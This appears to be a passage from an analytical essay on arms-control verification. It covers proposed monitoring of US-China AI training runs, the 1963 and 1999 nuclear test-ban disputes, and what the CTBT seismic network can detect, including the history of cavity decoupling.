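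The two assessments differ partly because they concern different limits. Inspectors enforcing a ban on military AI would have to know what each system was for, while those enforcing a limit on all training runs above a certain size would need to know only the size. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the powers could have banned the manufacture of all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the ban would have harmed the civilian economy. A general limit on training would also harm the civilian economy, and inspectors might still see more than they need to check.

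### Who decides what is adequate

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the facts determine how much monitoring a treaty needs. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote *The Politics of Verification* (1999), thinks politics plays a larger part. As Daley summarises the argument, the known limits and false alarm rates of instruments narrow the range of reasonable answers, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. In 1963, Washington wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Moscow offered three, and neither number came from a technical expert. Krass had similarly held in the 1980s that "how much is enough" has no general answer and that the parties must settle it for each agreement.

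An opponent of a treaty can exploit this freedom. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that governments agreed on verification when the important players at home and abroad wanted an accord and believed that workable checks would not cost too much. Players who opposed an accord made real design problems worse to block it. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, describe an example from talks on two testing treaties between 1982 and 1990. Opponents of a complete test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American measurements, then called it a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring.

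Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic hawks can block agreements only because any inspection strict enough to satisfy them would be unsafe for the other side. If Gallagher is right, some hawks would still object even if engineers made strict inspection safe.

### How the problems feed one another in AI

Daley argues that in AI these difficulties form a loop. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. He assumes both countries want this advance warning, though a country that expects to win a decisive lead might not.

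Each side fears espionage, so it restricts what the monitors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use this doubt to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

AI speeds this up because it can also analyse the data. A series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also consider what its rival's future systems could extract from data stored today. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about using AI to monitor arms control in general. States accept a device more readily if they can confirm what it collects. A host can fix the direction and resolution of a camera, but cannot stop a human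 inspector from looking around and remembering. It also cannot be sure how a rival's secret algorithms analyse the data or what they find.

Daley's main remedy is to let inspectors learn whether a country is complying without learning its secrets, and to let that country check what left the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one way to do this. Developers would put models, data and code into a computing cluster whose security both countries had confirmed, and little more than a verdict on compliance could come out.

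Cryptographers have a stronger ideal, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a drug company's claim about a secret molecule. An outsider needs a sample to repeat the laboratory test, and the sample reveals the molecule's structure. Daley thinks no one has proven that any such method would hold up against a hostile state across a whole monitoring system.

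Daley also wants scientists to test monitoring methods jointly before governments commit to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later built its ideas into the CTBT's verification system. That took two decades, so he proposes short, repeated trials for AI, with teams that try to defeat the monitoring and publish how uncertain their results are. Opponents would then have to dispute the measurements. He expects this to slow the loop but not end it.

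It is plausible that asking for more inspection can create a loop that makes agreement harder, but nobody has yet negotiated an AI agreement that could confirm this. In the INF talks, agreement became easier once Washington reduced its demands.

### Telling a sincere demand from a pretext

Officials misjudge each other's motives even within one department. In *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, Ford (2011) recalls a State Department dispute from 2003 and 2004, when Ford was a senior official in its verification bureau. The bureau wanted strict checks on any nuclear deal with North Korea. Its critics suspected it of trying to wreck the talks, and the bureau suspected them of not caring whether North Korea cheated. Ford trusts that both suspicions were wrong.

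A government's behaviour is better evidence. One can ask what it would do if the verification problem disappeared. As Gallagher notes, the Reagan administration answered this when it announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if satisfactory verification was possible.

SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, another chapter of Krass's book, gives an example from the first SALT talks. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. In the INF talks, by contrast, the United States reduced its inspection demand to something it could accept at home, and signed when the Soviets agreed.

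A sincere government should usually be able to say what size of violation it needs to detect, how reliably and how soon. It should accept the same inspections itself, and it should not raise its demands merely because the other side has met them. These signs are not conclusive, because new evidence can justify a stricter standard, and a government may keep its detection threshold secret so that a cheater cannot stay just below it.

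Gallagher (2002), in *Verification and advanced co-operative security*, reports that the George W. Bush administration rejected proposed checks on biological weapons because they would miss secret work and also expose American secrets. An opponent looking for excuses might make both objections, but so might an honest government that needed more inspection than it could safely accept.

The Reagan administration made the same two complaints in 1984 about a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe treat them as evidence of a real technical problem. SIPRI's chapter cites an analysis that concluded many of the officials opposed any such agreement. It also notes that other experts thought a ban would be highly verifiable. Officials who oppose a treaty can still be right about its defects, so knowing their motive mainly helps negotiators judge whether fixing those defects would win their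 support.

Governments that ask for little verification can have mixed motives too. Gallagher observes that they may do so because they want to protect their own secrets or have no real interest in limits on their own forces.

### The case for having no treaty

Sceptics reply that there should be no treaty with a state that cannot accept enough inspection. Lower limits need stricter checking, so the inspection required can be extensive. Ford points out that under a ban on nuclear weapons in North Korea, inspectors would have to catch almost everything, and a regime that fears openness at home may never allow that. In such cases, Ford says, no deal may be better than a bad one. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, goes further, doubting that hostile states will limit weapons they consider essential. It also complains that Washington ignores violations to protect the negotiating process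 and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

Coe and Vaynman's model supports the sceptics wherever the inspection needed to deter cheating exceeds what the other side can safely accept. It does not support them if they demand near-certainty when less inspection would deter cheating. Negotiators can also choose a limit that needs less access. Coe and Vaynman point to the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole, but access to the bases could have helped the United States choose bombing targets, and Iran might have rejected any deal that included it. A narrower limit does not answer NIPP's complaint about ignored violations, which is about how governments respond to violations, not how they inspect for them.

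## Nuclear test bans: the inspection dispute of 1963 and the Senate vote of 1999

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried from 1958 to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. Underground tests remained legal. In 1996 diplomats completed a treaty to ban those too, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, after opponents warned that small tests would go undetected.

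In both episodes, the demand for better verification was only one of the obstacles to a useful treaty, and in 1999 it was probably not the largest.

### The Geneva experts and the muffled bomb

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how monitors could check a test ban. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. An underground explosion may produce little detectable evidence beyond a tremor, which can be hard to distinguish from the thousands caused by earthquakes every year. The experts proposed a worldwide network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to identify most explosions of at least five kilotons (the energy released by 5,000 tons of TNT), about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit places where a tremor remained unexplained. Treaty talks opened that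 October, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing.

Within months, American scientists were less confident. Underground tests in Nevada that October had produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, which meant that more earthquakes would produce signals like those of a five-kiloton bomb. Then Albert Latter and other physicists at RAND calculated that a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. An explosion in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong shock, but the pressure on the walls of a big enough cavity is too low to do that. Latter's group thought the signal might shrink as much as 300-fold.

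American negotiators took the new findings to Geneva, where Soviet negotiators resisted reopening what the experts had settled. It was hard for Soviet officials to tell whether the findings were genuine science or an excuse.

At that point decoupling was only a theory. A state that tried it would have to dig an enormous chamber in secret, dispose of the rock and hope that no radioactive gas leaked out. But the idea also exposed a limit of inspections. Inspectors rely on recorded tremors to decide where to go, so extra visits can help explain a tremor that monitors have detected but can't help find an explosion they missed.

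### Three visits or seven

The argument still came to centre on the number of visits. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three a year in August 1960, against an American proposal of 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By then both superpowers were testing again.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two leaders tried again to agree on a test ban. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year because he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that this would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already far fewer than the twelve to twenty Washington had wanted before. The governments published the letters on 20 January 1963. A senior American official thought the Soviet offer inadequate but hopeful, according to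 Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Bends on Nuclear Inspections*. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

Each side had some reason to think the other was bargaining in bad faith. Washington had cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven, while Moscow stayed at three. Khrushchev thought he had accepted an American number, and then the Americans asked for more.

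The value of four extra visits depended on how high the risk of exposure had to be to deter secret testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that instruments left 100 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year, that ten of them were secret tests, and that inspectors picked tremors at random and always recognised a test site when they reached one. Three visits would then expose at least one test 27 percent of the time, and seven visits 53 percent. Either offer would have deterred a state that required a 20 percent chance of exposure, but only the American offer of seven would have deterred one that required 40 percent.

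A single secret test is much harder to catch. In the same example, it would escape 97 percent of the time under the Soviet offer and 93 percent under the American one. Inspectors guided by intelligence would do better, but neither quota came close to airtight verification. It was reasonable for the Americans to ask for a moderate risk of exposure, but they could not show why seven visits were enough and five were not.

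Kennedy's own administration was divided over how many inspections it needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the official view that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, but argued that better seismology had made the insistence on inspection look unwarranted.

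### Why there was no full ban

At the final talks in Moscow, on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, that he would permit no inspections and was withdrawing his earlier offer of two or three. Harriman reported in a telegram, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that there was "obviously no use arguing". The envoys replied that their governments still preferred a full ban but would accept a ban limited to three environments, without inspection. The three powers signed the limited ban on 5 August.

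The United States went on to conduct about 700 underground tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500. Together, these tests make up more than half of all nuclear explosions in history.

Against that baseline, the dispute over inspections seems to have done great harm. The Soviet Union might have hidden some small tests under a full ban with three inspections a year, but without a full ban it tested legally hundreds of times, often at yields no one could have concealed. Science for Peace (1984), a Canadian group, lists tactical nuclear warheads, neutron bombs, and missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads as weapons that a full ban might have held back.

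The comparison assumes that four inspections were all that stood in the way of a full ban, and there are several reasons to doubt that. The first is that Khrushchev's fear of espionage blocked the ban as much as Kennedy's demand for visits did. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in the early 1960s, and travelling inspectors might have helped the Americans find them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, even the least inspection that Washington thought sufficient may have been more than Moscow thought safe. The two governments also had not agreed on how large an area inspectors could search or who would sit on the teams, so a compromise at five visits would have left much unsettled.

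Many officials also wanted to keep testing. Burr and Montford (2003), introducing declassified records on the 1963 treaty, describe pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium so that the United States could test low-yield battlefield weapons. Such pressure on both sides ended the moratorium and shaped the treaty. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported even the limited ban only with safeguards, including a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty with that promise in place, by 80 votes to 19. A ban that ruled out such a programme would have been much less likely to win the required two-thirds majority.

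France and China were also an obstacle to a full ban, which would have required the superpowers to stop testing while those two states carried on. Both refused to sign the 1963 treaty, and China exploded its first bomb the next year.

The quarrel over the number of inspections closed off a chance, possibly a small one, of a full test ban in early 1963. If Kennedy had accepted Khrushchev's offer of three annual inspections that January, he would have found out whether Khrushchev meant it. He would then have had to take the treaty to a Senate whose military advisers wanted more tests.

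### What the 1996 treaty offered

The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear testing since its last test in 1992. Between 1994 and 1996, negotiators in Geneva produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it.

The treaty's verification terms went far beyond anything offered in 1963. A network of 321 stations around the world would record tremors, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. Members could also use evidence from their own satellites and sensors. A member that suspected a test could request an on-site inspection, which would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the Executive Council agreed. Inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

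These inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. NTI's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* explains that this requires ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors in 1996, including the United States.

Clinton attached six safeguards to American membership, partly to reassure the weapons laboratories. The most important allowed the United States to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify that a crucial type of warhead was safe and reliable.

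### The opponents' case

Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who led the opposition in the Senate, called the treaty "unverifiable and unenforceable". A week before the vote, Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation explained the reasoning in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* (1999): the seismic network would miss tests of very low yield, and if it did catch a violator, the power to enforce the treaty lay ultimately with the UN Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any response. The second objection raises Iklé's question about what happens after detection, in a case where the most likely suspects could block a response.

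A third complaint concerned the word "explosion", which the treaty does not define. Clinton had announced in 1995 that the United States understood the ban as "zero yield", so that even the smallest self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction would violate it. Opponents feared that other countries would read it more loosely. The Hoover Institution points out that Russia and China have declared moratoria without specifying what counts as a test or referring to zero yield. Daryl Kimball campaigned for the treaty in 1999 and now directs the Arms Control Association, a pro-treaty research group in Washington. In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he counters that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban as zero yield.

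Together, these points make the classic argument that a weakly verified limit binds only the honest party. Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, told senators that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. Similarly, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary on the vote, the treaty would restrict the American arsenal more than those of other nuclear powers.

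### With the treaty or without it

Supporters, who did not claim that the monitoring was perfect, said that opponents were asking the wrong question. In the floor debate of 8 October (Congressional Record 1999), Senator Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, urged colleagues to compare how secure the United States would be after rejecting the treaty and after ratifying it. Arlen Specter, one of the few Republicans in favour, asked, "With or without the treaty, where are we better off?" He conceded that verification would miss some low-yield tests and called the decision a balance of risks.

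Biden had made the same point in committee the day before. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000) records him recalling how Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in 1963, defended the limited ban. Dirksen cited Abraham Lincoln's view that one should judge a policy by whether it has "more evil than good", since hardly anything is wholly one or the other.

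Supporters made two arguments about this no-agreement baseline. The first was that a test small enough to hide would achieve little. Defence Secretary William Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, were among the witnesses who told the Armed Services Committee that undetected low-yield tests would not be militarily significant. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, also by Kimball, adds that an explosion below a few hundred tons is too small to show whether a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon works. Robinson disagreed, testifying that tests below a kiloton could be useful for certain designs.

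The second argument was that the treaty would help the United States detect nuclear tests by putting monitoring stations in places American intelligence could not otherwise reach and by creating a right to request inspections. Ralph Alewine, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programme office, described the network as "a big system at 25 cents on the dollar", because the United States paid about a quarter of the cost and received data it could not get alone.

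On verification alone, the supporters had the better argument. Other states could test secretly whether or not the United States ratified. The treaty could only make secret testing harder, unless it led Washington to relax its own monitoring, and two of Clinton's six safeguards committed the government to improving that monitoring. Opponents replied that the United States would be worse off with the treaty because its own weapons would decay, an argument that had little to do with verification.

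### The stockpile

Spring thought the "most important flaw", ahead of verification and enforcement, was that a permanent ban would put the country on an irreversible path to nuclear disarmament. Warheads age, plutonium changes as it decays, and engineers cannot fully trust a modified weapon that they have never exploded. By 1987, a third of the warhead types that had entered the stockpile had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases testing had revealed the problem.

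Kimball countered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories, which examined about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Engineers found fewer than 1 percent of them through nuclear tests and nearly all the rest by taking weapons apart and inspecting the pieces. Of 387 tests since 1970, just one revealed a flaw caused by ageing. Both sets of figures can be right, since Spring's cover whole designs, including early ones that entered service with mistakes in them, while Kimball's cover individual defects. Kimball's figures are more relevant to an ageing arsenal of proven designs, though Spring's are more relevant if the country will need new ones.

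In the hearings, the laboratory directors warned that the programme for maintaining warheads without testing, which relied on computer simulation and laboratory experiments, was entering "uncharted waters" and might not succeed. The next day they wrote jointly that there could "never be a guarantee", but that they were confident in the programme if Congress fully funded it. Several senators treated the lack of a guarantee as a reason to vote against the treaty.

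The senators applied the same airtight standard to America's own warheads. They wanted certainty that the arsenal would work forever, which no scientist could give. Unlike the demand for perfect detection, this demand could not have been addressed by better monitoring. A senator who believed that the treaty would destroy the American deterrent would have considered it a bad bargain even if sensors could detect every test.

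### Politics and the calendar

A third explanation is that senators voted according to their view of Clinton. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held the treaty back for two years. He wanted the administration to submit the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and changes to a missile defence treaty first, and neither had anything to do with test monitoring. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings. In September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up Senate business until the treaty was debated.

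Meanwhile Kyl had been counting votes. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 opponents can stop it, and Kimball reports that Kyl had 34 by 14 September. Terry Deibel, in "The Death of a Treaty" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2002), counts 42 of the 55 Republicans by the end of the month. Trent Lott, the majority leader, then offered the Democrats a vote within days, and after demanding action all summer they felt unable to refuse. They had not known about Kyl's campaign, and the White House had not organised one of its own. Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, faults Clinton for never appointing anyone to run the effort.

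The schedule left 12 days between the agreement and the vote. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports a White House comparison with earlier treaties, in which the INF Treaty had received 23 days of hearings in the Foreign Relations Committee and nine days on the Senate floor. The CTBT got one day in that committee, three in the Armed Services Committee, and at most 18 hours of debate. Each party could offer only one amendment, so senators with doubts about verification had almost no way to attach conditions that would have addressed those doubts. Two years earlier, bargaining over similar conditions had rescued the treaty banning chemical weapons.

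When it became clear that the treaty would lose, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. In return for a delay, Helms demanded that Clinton ask in writing for the treaty to be withdrawn and promise not to bring it back during the rest of his presidency. Clinton asked for a delay but would not make the promise. A few senators, including Kyl and Helms, then blocked a compromise between the party leaders. On 13 October every Republican voted to proceed, including the four who supported the treaty, and it failed by 51 votes to 48.

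Lott insisted afterwards that the vote had been about "the substance of the treaty". The best evidence for this, given in the Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*, is that Richard Lugar, a Republican who had consistently supported arms control, opposed the treaty. Lugar complained that the process was rushed and politicised, but he also objected to the treaty itself, arguing among other things that it would be hard to verify and weakly enforced.

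### How much verification mattered

The evidence suggests that verification was not the main cause of the treaty's defeat. Kyl had enough votes to block it three weeks before the first witness spoke. Helms's conditions for calling off the vote did not include better monitoring. Spring and James Schlesinger, the former defence secretary who helped Kyl lobby Republicans, objected above all to giving up testing for good. They would probably have opposed the treaty even if the verification problem had disappeared, which is the test Gallagher applies to reluctant governments.

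It is less clear whether better verification would have changed the votes of less committed senators. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. By Deibel's count, 24 Republicans signed the letter asking for a delay. At most four of them voted for the treaty, so 20 to 24 asked for a delay and then voted no. Better verification could have saved the treaty only by winning over nearly all of this group, and some of them were mainly worried about the stockpile. That might have been possible with months of hearings and the freedom to attach conditions, but it was not possible in 12 days.

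Kimball, who campaigned for ratification, has reasons to blame tactics and partisanship, and Lott had reasons to deny them. Deibel gives weight to both views, and also points out that doubts about verification were more damaging than they had to be because the treaty banned tests of any size forever. Senators therefore felt they needed near-certainty about monitoring, the stockpile and even the future of war. A ban on tests above, say, one kiloton, with a chance to leave after ten years, would have required much less certainty.

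After the vote, two former national security officials, Arnold Kanter and Brent Scowcroft, proposed a time limit and an allowance for small tests. The United States had already considered similar terms and dropped them because other countries objected strongly. States without nuclear weapons did not want a treaty that let the nuclear powers continue small tests. A threshold would also have created a new verification problem, since monitors would have had to measure the size of an explosion as well as detect it. Kimball thought it naive to expect 155 signatories to reopen the text.

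The 1999 vote therefore gives only limited support to the claim that demands for airtight verification block agreements. Opponents treated the possibility of tiny hidden tests as reason enough to reject the treaty, and they seldom said what a cheater would gain from such tests. But most would have voted no anyway on other grounds, and the gap in monitoring gave them an additional argument.

### A moratorium without inspectors

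Hours after the vote, Clinton said that the United States would continue its moratorium on testing. The administration also asked General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to find out what might change senators' minds. In his report of January 2001, Shalikashvili recommended ratification, more money for monitoring, and a joint review by the Senate and the administration ten years later. The president would be prepared to withdraw if the review left grave doubts about the treaty's value. This plan would have dealt with the worry about the treaty's permanence without renegotiating the text, but the report came in the last weeks of Clinton's presidency.

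George W. Bush's administration opposed ratification but kept the testing moratorium, as Nagan and Slemmens document with official statements from 2002 and 2007. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but never brought the treaty to a vote. Donald Trump's first administration ended official support for ratifying it. According to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), officials debated conducting a test in 2020 to gain leverage over Russia and China, but decided against it.

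Senators rejected the test ban in 1999 partly because other countries might cheat, but the United States then observed it for decades anyway, without the right to request an inspection. This comes close to what critics of weak verification fear most, since the country restrained itself and could not inspect its rivals' test sites. The opponents did preserve the freedom to resume testing without leaving a treaty, which they valued. American ratification alone would not have made inspections possible, because other states among the 44 whose ratification was required had not ratified either.

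Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. It remains a signatory, and Vladimir Putin presented the change as matching the American position. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Moscow still blames Washington for the fact that the treaty has not entered into force. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification is required for it to take effect had not, including the United States, Russia and China.

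### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that he had given the order to the Pentagon, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Some listeners thought he meant missile tests. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were of a weapon's other parts and were "not nuclear explosions", as ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025) reported.

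U.S. policy has since moved closer to explosive testing. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of a secret low-yield test in 2020, which China denies and no independent body has confirmed. Thomas DiNanno, the department's senior arms control official, told a UN conference that Trump's order had referred to Russian and Chinese nuclear tests. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes his statement in support of resuming tests. Christopher Yeaw, another senior State Department official, then said that the United States would not remain at "an intolerable disadvantage" (quoted in Jewish World Review), a phrase Robinson had used in 1999.

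Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of American warheads, has become less definite in opposing nuclear tests. At a confirmation hearing in 2025, he said he "would not advise testing" above the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, according to AIP. At a Senate hearing in 2026, he said the decision was the president's, according to the South China Morning Post's *US Senate warns of China's nuclear capabilities hours before Xi-Trump summit*.

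According to an estimate in ExchangeMonitor, the NNSA would need two to three years to prepare an underground test, or six to ten months for a simple one. As of October 2026, the United States had not resumed testing. Specialists consulted for *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that if it did, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up with American knowledge. The United States has held more than half of all nuclear tests, so it has the most to lose from a new round. Supporters of the CTBT made the same argument in 1999.

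In the autumn of 2026 the administration was also working on the verification problem. On 30 September NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the blast imitated a decoupled one, so American scientists were still studying the method of evasion that RAND physicists had worked out in 1959. A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* that Washington was pressing Beijing for visits to each other's nuclear sites. Kimball has proposed voluntary measures of this kind at former test sites until the treaty enters into force. If the visits included China's test site at Lop Nur, Americans would gain some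 of the access that the CTBT's inspections were meant to provide, but only for as long as China allowed it.

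## What nuclear test monitoring has been able to detect

When the Senate voted on the test ban in 1999, only about a third of the treaty's monitoring stations were sending data, so both sides had to guess how well the finished network would work. The network is now nearly complete, and measurements since then show that a state could probably hide a test of a few tons, as opponents warned, but would have great trouble hiding one of several kilotons, as supporters argued.

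### Four kinds of sensor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the International Monitoring System. The table shows how many stations the CTBTO had certified by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Sensor | What it picks up | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shaking in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
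| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 |

Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests, but they cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical blast shakes the ground in the same way. That evidence can come from radioactive xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with rock and so may seep to the surface and drift to an air-sampling station, though this can take weeks and sometimes never happens.

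The test ban treaty's monitoring network was designed to reliably detect and locate a one-kiloton explosion. *Verifying the CTBT* (Meier 1999), a reply to critics in the Senate, pointed out that the network had already done better in August 1998, when nine stations on five continents located a 100-ton chemical explosion in Kazakhstan. Three months earlier, however, India had announced two tests of less than a kiloton that foreign seismologists could not find in their records. Either the instruments missed them or the explosions were much smaller than India said.

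### From a tremor to a yield

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude. For a bomb packed tightly into hard rock, a common formula is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A one-kiloton explosion produces a seismic magnitude of 4.45, a 100-ton explosion produces 3.7, and a 10-ton explosion produces just under 3. These figures are approximate because dry, loose ground absorbs much more of the energy than granite does.

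Smaller explosions are also harder to distinguish from earthquakes, which become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A tenfold cut in yield lowers an explosion's magnitude by 0.75, so analysts have to distinguish it from five or six times as many earthquakes.

Analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes mainly by comparing two kinds of seismic wave. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start far below any shaft a state could use for a test. If only one or two stations record a faint signal, analysts may be unable to measure depth or compare the waves well, so they may detect an event without being able to identify it.

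### The threshold depends on the place

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2002 and 2012. The 2002 panel concluded that a complete monitoring network could detect and identify explosions in hard rock down to about 100 tons anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It put the limit at 10 tons or less for Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. The 2012 panel found that the network's detection threshold was well below one kiloton worldwide.

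CTBTO (2026) gives a more cautious figure of about 500 tons for explosions that the system can identify as consistent with a nuclear test. Some of the difference arises because the CTBTO's figure is a general one for its own network, while governments and universities run many more instruments and can concentrate on suspicious places. At old test sites, analysts can also search for new signals with the same shape as those recorded from past tests. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2020 study by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought such matching might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

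Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, tried the method on a large area of western China that includes the Lop Nur test site. The CTBTO's reviewed catalogue for the region is complete only to about magnitude 4, or roughly 250 tons by the formula above. It lists one event for three days in June 2020. Kitov's automatic search of the same stations' data found 30, though analysts had not yet confirmed them. Twenty of the 30 happened within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry.

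That is about ten events a day, or more than 3,500 a year, in one part of one country. A lower threshold therefore gives analysts far more harmless events to explain.

### Muffled tests

All these thresholds assume that the state isn't trying to muffle the explosion. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield is a factor of about 70, which the United States achieved in 1966 with a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt dome. RAND physicists had calculated a factor of 300 for a large cavity. Liang reports that, according to the 2012 panel, a cavity in hard rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of only 20 to 40. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock.

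The Soviet Union set off a larger explosion, of roughly ten kilotons, in a salt cavity at Azgir in 1976. Kitov writes that instruments outside the country did not detect it, but the American seismologist Lynn Sykes reported that foreign stations recorded it. Because there have been so few nuclear experiments, much of the evidence comes from chemical explosions. In long, tunnel-like cavities, the seismic signal from these was reduced by a factor of only about five to ten. The American experiment of September 2026 that Trevithick described also used a tunnel.

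Both panels thought that a state could hide much less than the 10 to 20 kilotons one gets by multiplying the CTBTO's 500 tons by 20 to 40. The 2002 panel judged that no state could be confident of hiding more than one or two kilotons. The 2012 panel considered concealment credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and below a few hundred tons at well-monitored locations.

Muffling a nuclear test in an underground cavity becomes much harder as the yield grows. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton test needs a cavity about 40 metres across, which means removing more than 30,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. Ten kilotons would need about ten times as much digging. Radioactive gas may also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers missed. Salt seals better, but monitors can watch regions with thick salt deposits more closely.

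A state that muffles a test by exploding the device in an underground cavity also can't be sure how well the muffling will work until afterward. If the yield is higher than planned, the cavity will be too small and the signal too strong. A government with a lot to lose from exposure would probably test well below the largest yield that could in theory be hidden.

### The North Korean record

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1998. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (CTBTO, *The International Monitoring System*). The yields below are approximate ranges from outside estimates.

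| Test | Magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1 kiloton |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 2–5 kilotons |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 6–16 kilotons |
| January 2016 | 4.9 | 7–16 kilotons |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 10–25 kilotons |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 100–250 kilotons |

In each case the CTBTO's computers produced a first estimate of the time, place and size within about two hours. The 2006 test is the most informative, because the explosion was smaller than the network was designed to detect and the network was little more than half built. More than 20 of its seismic stations still recorded the explosion.

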